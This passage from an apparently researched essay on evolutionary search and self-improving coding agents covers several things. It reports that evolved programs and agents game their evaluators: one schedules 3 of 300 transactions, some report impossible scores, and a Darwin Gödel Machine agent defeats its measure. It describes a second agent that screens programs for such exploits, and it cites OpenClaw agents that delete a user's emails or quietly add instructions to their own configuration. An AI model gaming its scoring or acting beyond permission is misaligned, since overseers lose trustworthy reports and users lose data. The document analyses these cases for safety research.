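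A rare exploit can also distort an average. Two of the 40 runs of another strategy, AdaEvolve, ended with the trick of scheduling only three transactions out of 300. The better of the two scored 21,277, which raised AdaEvolve's average to 4,766, the highest of the three strategies. If the other exploit scored about the same, the remaining 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which is lower than the averages of the other two strategies. A researcher who picked three of the 40 runs at random would have had a 15% chance of including at least one exploit.

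Repeated runs can also show how often exploits occur with a particular evaluator. In the cost comparison, the best program failed a completeness check in 3 of 120 transaction runs. The same happened in 22 of 120 runs on scheduling language-model requests, although a filter removed those programs before scoring. It never happened on the Heilbronn problem or circle packing, where the evaluators included a check of the output. With a different language model, none of the 118 best transaction programs that the researchers checked used the exploit, but the difference from 3 in 120 could be due to chance.

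Measuring this variation takes a lot of computation. Forty runs of one strategy on one task used 194 million tokens on average. It is also hard to choose how to divide a smaller budget between more runs and longer runs, because the best split depends on both the strategy and the task. On a task about scheduling language-model requests, with a budget of about 800 programs, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, and a third strategy, OpenEvolve, did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. Oved and colleagues say that how to predict the best split without trying many is still an open question. The language model's general ability is not a reliable guide either, since *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) finds that a model's basic capability and its effectiveness in guiding a search are distinct.

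### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how far an engineer can work out what an evolved program will do by reading it instead of repeating runs. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it sorts every list correctly. The same is true of any other property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

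To prove this for sorting, suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any given program sorts every list. Take any program P and build a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts its input by a reliable method. The new program sorts every list if P stops, and never sorts anything if P runs forever. Running the checker on the new program would therefore tell us whether P stops. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so the checker cannot exist.

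The theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular program. AlphaEvolve's recipe for multiplying 4 by 4 matrices works on infinitely many pairs of matrices, but comparing 4,096 coefficients is enough to prove it correct for all of them. An imperfect checker can also be useful if it may answer "don't know" and the engineer discards any program that gets this answer.

The difficulty of proving a program correct depends on how it works. EQU takes two 32-bit strings, so there are 2^64 possible pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. But if a program computes its output only by applying nand to matching bits, every position works the same way, and testing the four possible pairs of bits (00, 01, 10 and 11) proves the program correct for all inputs. A program that also shifted bits sideways or did arithmetic could need a much longer proof.

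Rice's theorem is about the functions that programs compute, so it also doesn't apply to the tone circuit's errors in the heat, which came from physical properties of the chip.

Chance limits forecasts in a different way, because a random event early in a run can change everything after it. Forecasts about many runs are still possible. FunSearch found its record cap set in 4 of 140 runs, so a single run has roughly a 3% chance of finding it, and 100 runs have about a 94% chance of finding it at least once. Such figures apply only while the set-up stays the same. For example, the success rate for EQU dropped from 46% to zero when the researchers stopped rewarding the simpler functions.

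### Expecting success without foreseeing the means

A forecaster may be able to predict success without any previous runs. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines being in an unfamiliar city, where a friend drives him to the airport. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn but is confident that they will arrive, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city. Similarly, he can expect Garry Kasparov to win a chess game without being able to predict the moves. That forecast relies on knowing what Kasparov wants and believing he is good enough to get it.

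Yampolskiy (2019) makes a related argument that it is impossible to precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. This does not rule out Yudkowsky's kind of forecast, which is about the outcome of those actions.

In a discussion of the post *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, one reader objects that coin tosses also combine unpredictable steps with a predictable total. Nobody can predict each toss, but about half of a long series will be heads, and a coin is not an intelligent optimiser. This pattern is therefore not enough to identify an optimiser. But the proportion of heads is predictable because chance differences average out, while the driver's destination is predictable because the driver can make up for a different starting point or a wrong turn. Evolutionary search allows both kinds of forecast. The timer runs all passed 95 because selection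 kept improving whatever each seed supplied, while the 46% rate for EQU is a statistic about many populations.

Yudkowsky's argument requires the forecaster to know the goal, and the goal of an evolutionary search is whatever its evaluator measures. Someone who expected AdaEvolve to find a program with a very high transaction score would have been right, but the program was an exploit. The airport forecast would fail in the same way if a taxi company paid drivers whenever the passenger's phone reported being there and the driver knew how to fake the signal.

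A forecaster who knows about a flaw can apply the argument to the real scoring rule and expect a strong optimiser to exploit the flaw, but even this forecast would usually have been wrong for the transaction task. All 120 runs had the flaw, and exploiting it could raise the score more than fourfold, yet 117 runs ended with a program that scheduled every transaction.

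## What makes evolved solutions reliable, and what does it cost?

A search that tests timers only at room temperature does not select for ones that also keep time in the heat. An engineer who needs such timers can add tests at high temperatures, prevent the search from building anything that depends on heat, or check the winners before using them. Each remedy has worked in some experiments, but it can add testing time, limit the designs the search can try, or reduce performance.

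### Five chips instead of one

Thompson ended the 1997 paper on the tone circuit with a plan for making such circuits robust. It called for about ten chips of the same type, from separate batches so that they differed as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary. Each candidate's score would depend on how well it performed on all the chips. Testing 250,000 candidates on ten chips in turn, at five seconds a test, would take nearly five months. Testing on all ten at once would take only the original two weeks, so the main cost would be equipment. Thompson warned that success was "not certain", because the tests could not cover every combination of conditions.

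Thompson later built an apparatus that exposed candidate circuits to a controlled range of conditions. Whitley and colleagues say he called it the Evolvatron. Gordon and Bentley describe the experiment in *Evolving Hardware*. Thompson listed everything known to affect the tone circuit, including temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, nearby electronics and position on the chip. He then kept five chips at the limits of those ranges and let the final population of the original run evolve further on them. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

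Thompson and Layzell later repeated the tone task with similarly varied tests and an optional 6 MHz clock, which the evolved circuit used. The new design behaved exactly the same in a digital simulator as it did on the real chip, although nothing in the set-up required this. The original circuit had never worked in simulation. A design that needs only the digital behaviour of its cells should also be much easier to move to another chip.

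This result counts against a simple trade-off between freedom and predictability. The search had one more component to use than before and could still have built a clockless circuit, but it produced something easier to model because the score now rewarded robustness. The circuit was still unconventional, with many brief stray signals, and Gordon and Bentley conclude that standard design methods cannot produce some useful digital circuits. Unlike the original, the new circuit depended on an external clock.

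Varied tests also need to include ordinary conditions. Adrian Stoica and colleagues further evolved circuits that had failed at extreme temperatures, running the evolution at those temperatures. The circuits recovered, but after 200 generations many performed worse under standard conditions, where they had previously worked perfectly.

Evolution can produce some robustness without extra tests. It tends to settle on designs whose slight variants also score well, because a parent with mostly broken offspring leaves few descendants. Such designs often survive faults that resemble mutations. Layzell traced the spare solutions in his evolved populations to remnants of older designs, which remained in genes that the populations' members no longer used. Relying on such spares requires storing the population and retesting it after each failure.

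### Average or worst case

A team that tests each candidate in several conditions has to combine the results into one score. Suppose two designs perform as follows.

| | Normal | Damp | Cold | Hot | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Design B | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

Selecting on the worst case instead of the average changes the choice from A to B. This guarantees a score of 78 in every condition, but it gives up 22 points in each of the three conditions where A works perfectly.

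The plain average assumes that all four conditions are equally common. If the device spends a fraction q of its time in the heat, A averages 100 − 80q, which equals B's 78 when q is 27.5%. If the device is hot only a tenth of the time, A averages 92. That higher average is a good reason to choose A for a radio that crackles at a score of 20, but not for brakes that would fail to stop the car.

The guarantee means giving up 22 points only because A and B are the only designs available. A third design that scored 100, 100, 100 and 79 would be the choice under either rule. Thompson's plan relied on the hope that such designs exist and that a search can find them. He saw good reason to think generalising could be made easier for evolution than specialising.

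Worst-case scoring also requires someone to find the worst case. Thompson faced this problem when he tried to make his robot controller tolerate faults in its 32 bits of memory. Testing every controller with each bit wrong in turn would have taken 32 times as long. Instead, he averaged the memory bits across the population in each generation to get a typical controller, and used it to choose the most damaging fault for the tests. Gordon and Bentley report that as the search concentrated on the single worst fault, the population lost some of its tolerance of the others. Eventually, the search produced controllers that could survive any single fault.

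Other experiments have included specific faults in the tests. Canham and Tyrrell evolved circuits on an emulated FPGA while introducing stuck logic values and short circuits. Their circuits tolerated faults far better than circuits evolved without faults, and the difference was too large to come only from faults landing in unused areas. In *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper-evident analog circuits*, Kim, Wong and Lipson (2009) evolved circuits to withstand partial short circuits and partial disconnections. They contrast the resulting designs, which had no single point of failure, with designs based on redundancy.

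### Noise in the simulator

Simulated tests are easy to vary, but a search can exploit the simulator's errors. John Koza and colleagues evolved many analogue circuits in a standard simulator that allowed extremely high currents, and the designs were impractical to build. The simulator also assumed a constant 27 °C, so selection did not favour circuits that worked at other temperatures.

Nick Jakobi, a researcher at the University of Sussex, proposed using noise to stop a search from relying on errors in the simulation. The designer lists the features of the world that a robot should depend on, such as the distance to a wall, and models those reasonably well. Everything else in the simulation varies at random from one trial to the next. A controller that exploits an accidental detail will score well in one trial and badly in another, so selection favours controllers that ignore it.

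In 1995 Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulations with no noise, realistic noise and twice the realistic amount, then ran them on the real robot. The robot's behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was realistic. Controllers evolved without noise could depend on overly exact details of the simulation, and those evolved with too much noise could come to depend on the noise itself.

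Noise also slows testing, because a lucky candidate can outscore a better one. Suppose two designs differ by 2 points, and each design's single-trial scores have a standard deviation of 10. Each design needs about 200 trials before the difference between their averages is twice its standard error. Halving the noise in an average takes four times as many trials.

Noise may help some searches. Morten Hartmann and colleagues evolved working adders and multipliers from simulated "messy gates", even when the gates' signals contained a lot of noise. They suggested that the noise smoothed the search by removing circuits that scored well only if every gate worked perfectly.

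Stoica and colleagues used a different safeguard, called mixtrinsic evolution. In each generation, they tested some circuits on real hardware and others in simulation. A design that relied on a quirk of one would do badly when it or its descendants were tested in the other. Later they used several simulators with different assumptions. One project evolved logic gates for manufacture as permanent chips, so it was impossible to test every candidate on the final hardware. Each candidate was given only some of the tests during evolution, and the finished designs were then given all of them. Some failed, so sampling the tests had let unreliable designs through. The designs that passed full validation also worked in silicon.

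### Restricted building blocks and proofs

A designer can also remove features that could make a circuit unreliable. Gordon and Bentley's earlier review, *On Evolvable Hardware*, describes how a Japanese laboratory evolved circuits for a chip that wore out after roughly 10,000 reconfigurations, far fewer than Thompson's run needed. The researchers had to use simulation, so they banned feedback. Without feedback, a circuit's settled output depends only on its current input, not on the exact delays of its gates, so the simulation and the chip had to agree.

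The ban on feedback guarantees this for every circuit in the search without adding testing time, but it also rules out memory. At any instant, the input to the tone circuit was either high or low, whichever tone was playing. A circuit without feedback could not have told the tones apart, because its signals would have died away within half a microsecond.

Some researchers have also restricted evolution by having it connect larger building blocks, such as ready-made adders and sine-wave generators, instead of single gates. This makes the search space smaller, but somebody has to choose suitable blocks. Thompson objected that large blocks may also make progress harder. Adding or removing an adder usually changes a circuit's behaviour far more than adding or removing a gate, so there are fewer small improvements to select.

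Some restricted designs are simple enough to check completely. A multiplier for two three-bit numbers has only 64 possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. For larger circuits, where that would take too long, an engineer can try to prove that the evolved circuit matches a trusted one. The usual method connects both circuits to the same inputs and adds logic that outputs 1 if their answers differ. A program called a solver then searches for an input that produces a 1, using logic to rule out large numbers of inputs at once. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits always agree.

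Suppose evolution replaces the expression "(a and b) or (a and not b)" with plain "a". The longer expression is true exactly when a is true, whatever b is, so a solver comparing the two would find no difference. The solver may run out of time on a very large circuit. An engineer can then try to prove only that a simpler supervising circuit will detect certain failures and reset the evolved one.

### Protecting the evaluator

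Evolved programs need protection against exploits as well as unfamiliar conditions. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a UC Berkeley study of AI-driven research on computer systems, argues that such research depends on reliable verifiers and lists robust evaluation as a best practice.

The standard defence against overfitting is to score the winning program after the run on held-out cases, which the search never used. This exposed the contest programs whose gains disappeared on private tests. Holding out cases leaves fewer for the search to learn from, and the held-out set loses its value if the team uses it repeatedly to choose between winners. For example, suppose 40 runs produce equally good programs, and the held-out score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The program with the highest score will appear about 2.2 points better than it really is.

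A held-out test also misses any exploit that works on every case. A program that schedules three transactions and skips the rest will score just as well on new transactions if the same flawed rule scores them. Preventing this requires an explicit check that the output meets the requirements. Bäuerle and colleagues describe mathematicians adding "cross-check" measurements to their AlphaEvolve experiments for this purpose, such as the best score among candidates with no violations.

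Strict checks can stall the search by giving no credit for near misses. This happened when one participant used AlphaEvolve to look for a small set of planes that together cut every edge of a shape. The AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit, with a heavy penalty for each missed edge. But the participant had pointed out that in this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case", so a candidate that scored well under the softer rule might still be far from a solution.

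The critique agent that screened AlphaEvolve experiments before they started used a prompt that listed patterns that had led to exploits in the developers' own work. Users could also run the evaluator on a few candidates in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and look at the results. Both steps take little time compared with a full run, which can take days. Bäuerle and colleagues say the critique agent caught common problems, but they report no detection or false-alarm rate, and they say there is limited evidence for their interface's simpler AI tools. Because exploits still got through, users often ran a short experiment, looked for exploits, fixed the evaluator and started again.

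### A second agent that reads the code

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) describe Vesper, a system that checks for scoring exploits during the search. A coding agent writes and tests each new program. After the evaluator scores it, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper bars suspected exploits from becoming parents, so later programs can't inherit them.

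The researchers tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square, with a budget of 40 million tokens per run. The second agent always used the cheaper of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. The table gives the best valid score from two runs of each version and the average number of programs per run.

| Model writing the programs | Second agent | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
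|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

With the stronger model and no second agent, some programs reported scores above 10 billion. The researchers discarded every score above 3 from these runs, and the best remaining score matched the best score with the second agent to five decimal places. These figures show no benefit from detection over the simple filter, although the researchers say that detection helped the stronger model. In another version, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. The second agent flagged 16.6% of programs in that version, and the best score was slightly lower with it than without it.

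Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single exploit can take over parent selection and make the rest of a search meaningless. That evidently did not happen here, since the unprotected runs still found excellent packings. Vesper splits its population into five islands, which may have limited the damage. Two runs per version are too few to show how often an unprotected search would fail.

The second agent also used part of the budget. With it switched on, the stronger model produced 25% fewer programs and the weaker model 8% fewer. The weaker model also reached a lower score, although it had no exploits for the agent to catch. Ishibashi and colleagues attribute the lower score to having fewer attempts, but with two runs it could also be chance.

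The experiment directly compares a weaker and a stronger model, which earlier studies of language-model exploits did not do. On this task, the more capable model exploited the evaluator more. The second agent flagged none of the weaker model's programs, but it ran on the same model and might have missed that model's exploits. The runs without a second agent are stronger evidence, because the weaker model never reported an impossible score in them.

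Nobody measured how accurate the second agent was. A flagged share of 7.8% fits very different possibilities, as two invented cases show.

| Per 1,000 programs | Sensitive judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Actual exploits | 30 | 130 |
| Exploits caught | 30 | 78 |
| Exploits missed | 0 | 52 |
| Honest programs flagged | 48 | 0 |
| Total flagged | 78 | 78 |

The sensitive judge blocks every exploit but also rejects 48 legitimate programs, perhaps including the most original ones, while the lenient judge lets 52 exploits become parents. Researchers would have to examine samples of both flagged and accepted programs by hand to tell which case is closer to the truth. Even a good detection rate may not be enough, because a judge that has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing each exploit has a 96% chance of missing at least one out of 30.

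Geometry partly establishes the filter's accuracy. The circles' total area cannot exceed that of the square, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. A cutoff of 3 therefore never rejects a valid packing. But a program that falsely reported 2.7 would pass and appear to beat the record easily. Checking all 325 pairs of circles for overlap, and checking that each circle lies within the square, would catch it. A second agent is more useful on tasks that lack such an exact check.

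### Conditions that nobody listed

People chose Thompson's range of test conditions, the critique agent's prompt and Kim and colleagues' two kinds of fault with particular problems in mind. A list of anticipated problems can also go out of date. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that in open-ended search, constraints that once worked may stop working as the system changes, so somebody has to keep updating them.

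A simulator that randomly and independently varies ten properties between two values each can produce 1,024 combinations of test conditions, most of which nobody has considered individually. But varied tests don't always lead to a general solution. Julian Miller and Peter Thomson tried to evolve a three-bit multiplier using only some of its 64 possible inputs. The evolved circuits failed on the rest, even when the researchers drew a new random selection every generation.

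Gordon and Bentley contrast this with Thompson's success on five chips. One likely reason for the difference is that neighbouring temperatures affect a circuit in similar ways, so a circuit that works at both ends of a range will often work in between. For multiplication, however, other researchers noted that each input carries equally important information, so correct answers for some inputs reveal little about the others. Miller and Thomson had more success with square roots when the missing cases affected only the least significant digits.

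A proof goes further than either approach because it covers every possible input, including those that no person or random generator would try. But it establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. One could prove that the output of GenProg's program, which returned an empty list, is always in order. Also requiring a proof that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input would rule out every incorrect sorting program, without anyone having to list the ways to cheat.

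## What follows for AI agents that are evolved or that rewrite themselves?

An agent is a program that chooses its own actions to achieve some result, such as fixing a bug or answering a customer. Its choices partly determine which situations it meets, so listing test conditions is harder for an agent than for a circuit. An agent that can write code can also produce the mutations in an evolutionary search by editing its own program. Several groups have built such systems since 2025. Their agents score better on benchmarks, but the gains often shrink or reverse on other tasks. Researchers disagree about how much safety work should come first.

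### Three levels of incentive

Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agent pursues. They illustrate this with human evolution, imagining that somebody had started it to produce beneficial intelligence. The right-hand column is an invented example.

| Level | Human evolution | A customer-support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective (what the designer wants) | Beneficial intelligence | Customers whose problems are solved |
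| Explicit incentives (what the search rewards) | Surviving and reproducing | Few customers writing back within a week |
| Agent incentives (what the agent pursues) | Food, sex and other desires | Short conversations |

The first two levels can already differ for circuits and sorting programs. If a support agent gave customers a false reply address, that would be an ordinary exploit of this gap. The second and third levels can differ only when the product has aims of its own. Suppose short, clear answers scored well in testing, and the agent came to aim at short conversations. On a medical helpline, it might cut off callers who needed time, even if the helpline scored it by a different rule.

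Human desires show the same gap. Hunger helped our ancestors survive, but Ecoffet and colleagues point out that in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without reproducing.

Ecoffet and colleagues think this gap has been good for humanity. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people have used it to question their desires and to pursue justice, love and knowledge. The researchers therefore suggest that designers of open-ended search might want agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. Much AI safety research instead aims to keep an agent's incentives close to what its designers intend. One reason is the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an extremely capable system can still pursue a worthless goal.

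But humans may see justice as an improvement on reproduction because they already value justice. An agent that outgrew its search rule might come to value something of no use to people. Ecoffet and colleagues say that what such an agent would value depends partly on whether moral truths exist independently of anyone's opinion, which philosophers have not settled. If such truths exist, capable agents may be more likely to arrive at the same ones as humans.

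### How far the analogy reaches

Most current agents use neural networks trained by gradient descent rather than evolution, and the two processes differ in how directly they shape behaviour. Human evolution shaped adult brains only indirectly, by selecting genes that guide how a brain grows and learns from experience. Gradient descent directly adjusts the connections that produce a network's behaviour, many times during training. Developers who notice a bad habit can also add training examples that penalise it, whereas nobody supervised human evolution.

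Neither process can distinguish between two motives that lead to the same behaviour in training. If every ripe fruit in a simulated world is red, an agent that seeks ripe fruit and an agent that seeks red objects will earn the same reward. They will behave differently only when someone puts a red stone or a ripe green pear in front of them. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of their 2025 paper, accepts that systems trained on a fixed objective can also take on goals that diverge from it. It argues that a fixed reward still gives observers some basis for prediction, because behaviour that earns a high reward is more likely than behaviour that earns a low one. Open-ended search does not give observers this basis for prediction.

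Human evolution therefore shows that a gap between reward and motive can arise, but we can't infer from it how likely such a gap is in a trained network or an evolved agent. The analogy fits best when evolution shapes an agent that then keeps learning on its own. The best-known self-modifying systems instead start with a language model already trained by gradient descent and evolve the software around it.

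### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a hypothetical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. The system evolves coding agents, each made up of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and working procedure. Only the harness changes, so what the model pursues comes largely from its original training, though new instructions can redirect it.

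The search starts with one simple agent. In each iteration, the system picks a parent agent. The parent examines the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. An archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, however low its score. An agent's chance of being picked as a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has, but never reaches zero.

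After 80 iterations over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes are ones a programmer might have made. For example, the starting agent could only overwrite whole files, but a descendant gained a tool for replacing a single passage. Other descendants began making several attempts and choosing the best.

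The archive seems to have helped. On SWE-bench, two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents, but later versions in the same line reached new highs. A system that always built on its latest version did worse overall, as did one in which the original agent wrote every change. In a side experiment, one agent got a perfect score by defeating the measure instead of fixing the problem that the measure was supposed to detect.

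The improvements partly carried over when the model or benchmark changed. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved harness solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting harness. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, but the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

### The 2026 successors

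The original system bases each change on a single failed task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of change. An agent can base a change on a comparison of its own behaviour on two tasks, or on how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. The second kind resembles crossover, but the agent adapts the other agent's approach to its own code instead of copying pieces of the other program. The paper compares this system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier successor to the original that picks parents partly by how well their descendants perform.

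In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit their own improvement procedure. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written step turns test results into suggested changes, but a hyperagent can rewrite that step too.

| System | Language model in the tests | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (SWE-bench), o3-mini (Polyglot) | 20.0% to 50.0% | 14.2% to 30.7% |
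| Hyperagents | Same settings as above | – | 8.4% to 26.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% to 73.3% | 50.8% to 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% to 78.3% | 50.8% to 93.2% |

The last two systems started with a higher SWE-bench score than the Darwin Gödel Machine finished with. Better language models probably explain most of this, although the task samples also differ. The Mendel system's five-point lead on SWE-bench is only three tasks out of 60, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their budget allowed few repeat runs. Its 15-point lead on Polyglot is more convincing. When the harnesses evolved on Polyglot were tested on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the Mendel harness raised the starting score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel harness lowered it to 13.3%.

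Hyperagents provide the most direct test of whether a system can get better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues took improvement procedures that had evolved on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept papers and designing rewards for simulated robots, and applied them to a third, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 iterations, the transferred procedures raised the median test score from 0 to 0.63, while the original procedure had a median of 0.

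That comparison makes the effect look larger than it is, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving answers in the wrong format. The advantage also nearly disappeared in longer runs that let the procedures keep changing. After 200 iterations, the runs with transferred agents reached 0.64 and the runs from scratch reached 0.61, which was not a statistically significant difference. The transfer gave the search a head start, but the results do not show that improvement was speeding up. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude about the field that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that the evidence does not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

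Hyperagents could not change how agents were scored or how parents were selected in the main experiments. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) relaxes this restriction by letting evaluators evolve alongside the agents. The objective stays fixed within each stage of the search but can change between stages. This allows work on tasks such as writing papers, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. But anyone forecasting the result must predict what the search will reward as well as how agents will respond.

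### Gains that come with losses

An agent can stop solving some tasks even as its average score rises. In *Beneath the Surface* (November 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues evolved 16 agents using four methods, two harnesses and two benchmarks. One benchmark had 97 banking tasks and the other had 89 coding tasks. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and attempted each task eight times.

The average success rate rose for 11 of the 16 agents, and the share of tasks solved at least once rose for ten. Every evolved agent solved some tasks that its starting version never had, but failed every attempt at some that the starting version had solved. One agent's average success rate on the banking tasks rose from 27.4% to 32.6%, though it gained the ability to solve 13 tasks and lost it for ten others. Of the 11 agents with better averages, eight cost more per attempt.

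Chance probably explains some of these exchanges. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If researchers tested the same agent twice, about a quarter of such tasks would appear lost and another quarter gained. The average success rate is less affected by chance, and it still fell for five agents.

Results on other benchmarks were also mixed. For seven of the eight agents evolved on banking tasks, the share of tasks solved in at least one attempt fell on a related benchmark, though never by more than one percentage point. On a new coding benchmark, that share rose for seven of the eight coding agents, but the average success rate fell for six. A coding agent could therefore solve a wider range of tasks while becoming less reliable.

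*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found no average benefit on unseen tasks, even within one benchmark. The researchers evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose between them, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose by 1.2 points, GPT-5.4's did not change, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell by 1.4.

Moving a harness to another model can improve or worsen that model's performance. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a harness built for one model raised a second model's success rate on security tasks by 24.5 points and lowered a third's by 12.2. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that a harness evolved for GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score by 3.8 points but lowered its score on tasks from one software project by 10.5.

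Other studies report large improvements. In *HarnessX* (2026), evolved harnesses added between 11 and 44 points on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and the weakest model gained the most. *TransHarness* (2026) suggests a reason strong agents are harder to improve: a change has to fix overlooked problems without disturbing what already works. The same change can therefore greatly help a weak agent and slightly harm a strong one. For example, suppose a change fixes 30% of the tasks an agent fails and breaks 5% of those it solves. Out of 100 tasks, an agent that solves 20 would gain 24 and lose one, while an agent that solves 90 would gain three and lose four or five.

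Wang and colleagues used their findings to revise one of the four methods. For example, when candidates tied for the best score, the new version preferred those with fewer lost tasks. The new version improved the average success rate by 3.5 to 7.9 points in all four settings, but it still lost one to five tasks in each. They tested it on the same two benchmarks that their findings came from, so its advantage may be smaller on others.

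### Should safety work come first?

Sheth and colleagues argue that people need to address the risks of open-ended agents in advance, because a safety check on today's version may not hold for later ones. If each change to an agent has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault after 80 successive changes is 55%.

They also cite two incidents involving OpenClaw, a program that runs AI agents. One agent began deleting a user's emails after losing an earlier instruction to ask first. Another set up a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Neither agent came from an evolutionary search, so these cases are evidence about unsupervised agents and self-modification, not about what open-ended search produces.

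The researchers building these systems think that open-endedness is necessary for continued progress and that they can manage the risks at the current scale. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in sandboxes with time limits, monitored the changes and kept a record of every agent's ancestry. They reported no harmful or malicious behaviour. They also suggest that self-improvement could make agents safer or easier to understand if the evaluation rewarded those qualities.

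The two sides have much in common. Sheth and colleagues also regard open-ended discovery as key to problems that nobody can solve by following a specified objective. In their title, they call for safety before deployment, which is compatible with experiments in a sandbox. But when they state their position, they write that people must address the risks "before further development", which would rule out much more of the current research.

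The experiments do not settle whether progress requires open-endedness in the strong sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better with an archive than without one, which supports keeping a variety of parents, including poor ones. But it used a fixed benchmark throughout, so the result is little evidence for or against giving up a fixed objective.

The proposed safeguards also have limits. A sandbox restricts what an agent can do during testing, but not after release. The archive records each change to the code, which partly answers Sheth and colleagues' worry that nobody will be able to trace how a behaviour arose. But it doesn't explain why a change had its effect, and Liu and colleagues warn that a harmful edit can persist in an agent's descendants.

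Whether people can review every agent depends on how fast the search produces them. Eighty agents in two weeks is about six a day, so one person could spend half an hour on each. A run that produced 10,000 in the same time would need about 45 people working eight hours every day to do the same. The hyperagent researchers say that current safeguards may become strained or infeasible as such systems grow more capable.

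### Foxes and cane toads

People could also act as breeders, choosing which agents reproduce and stopping dangerous ones. Ecoffet and colleagues cite tame foxes and domestic dogs as evidence that people can reshape what an open-ended process has already produced. They cite cane toads and killer bees as a warning about intervening in complex ecologies.

These examples conflict less than they seem to, because people controlled different things in each. The fox breeders chose which animals reproduced in every generation, and selected for the behaviour they wanted. The people who released the toads in Australia could not control what the toads ate or where they spread. The bees became a danger once they were breeding in the wild. The evidence favours repeated human selection in a closed setting as a way to keep control, and gives little reason to expect control after a release.

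Even the favourable examples may not carry over fully to software. People had years to watch thirty generations of foxes, whereas a coding agent can produce a new version in hours. Breeders can also judge only the behaviour they see. Ecoffet and colleagues note that human selection is expensive and suggest training a model of people's preferences to do some of it. That model would become part of the evaluator, so agents could exploit it too.

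Selection also cannot prevent damage that a dangerous agent does in its first test. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose research on searches that avoid dangerous candidates without running them. In one simple benchmark, a search would have to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without testing any robot that hits a wall.

### What carries over from circuits

Some conclusions from circuits and small programs also apply to agents because they follow from selection itself. An agent can score well by only appearing to do a task, or fail in conditions that the tests left out. The gamed measure and the uneven transfer results are as expected from this reasoning. Repeated runs, unseen tasks and output checks are therefore as necessary for agents as for circuits.

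The remedies may be harder to transfer to AI agents. Thompson made evolved circuits more robust by testing them at the limits of temperature, voltage and a few other known conditions. No comparable list covers the requests, tools and people that an agent might encounter. It is also unclear whether an agent that succeeds at two extremes would succeed in the situations between them.

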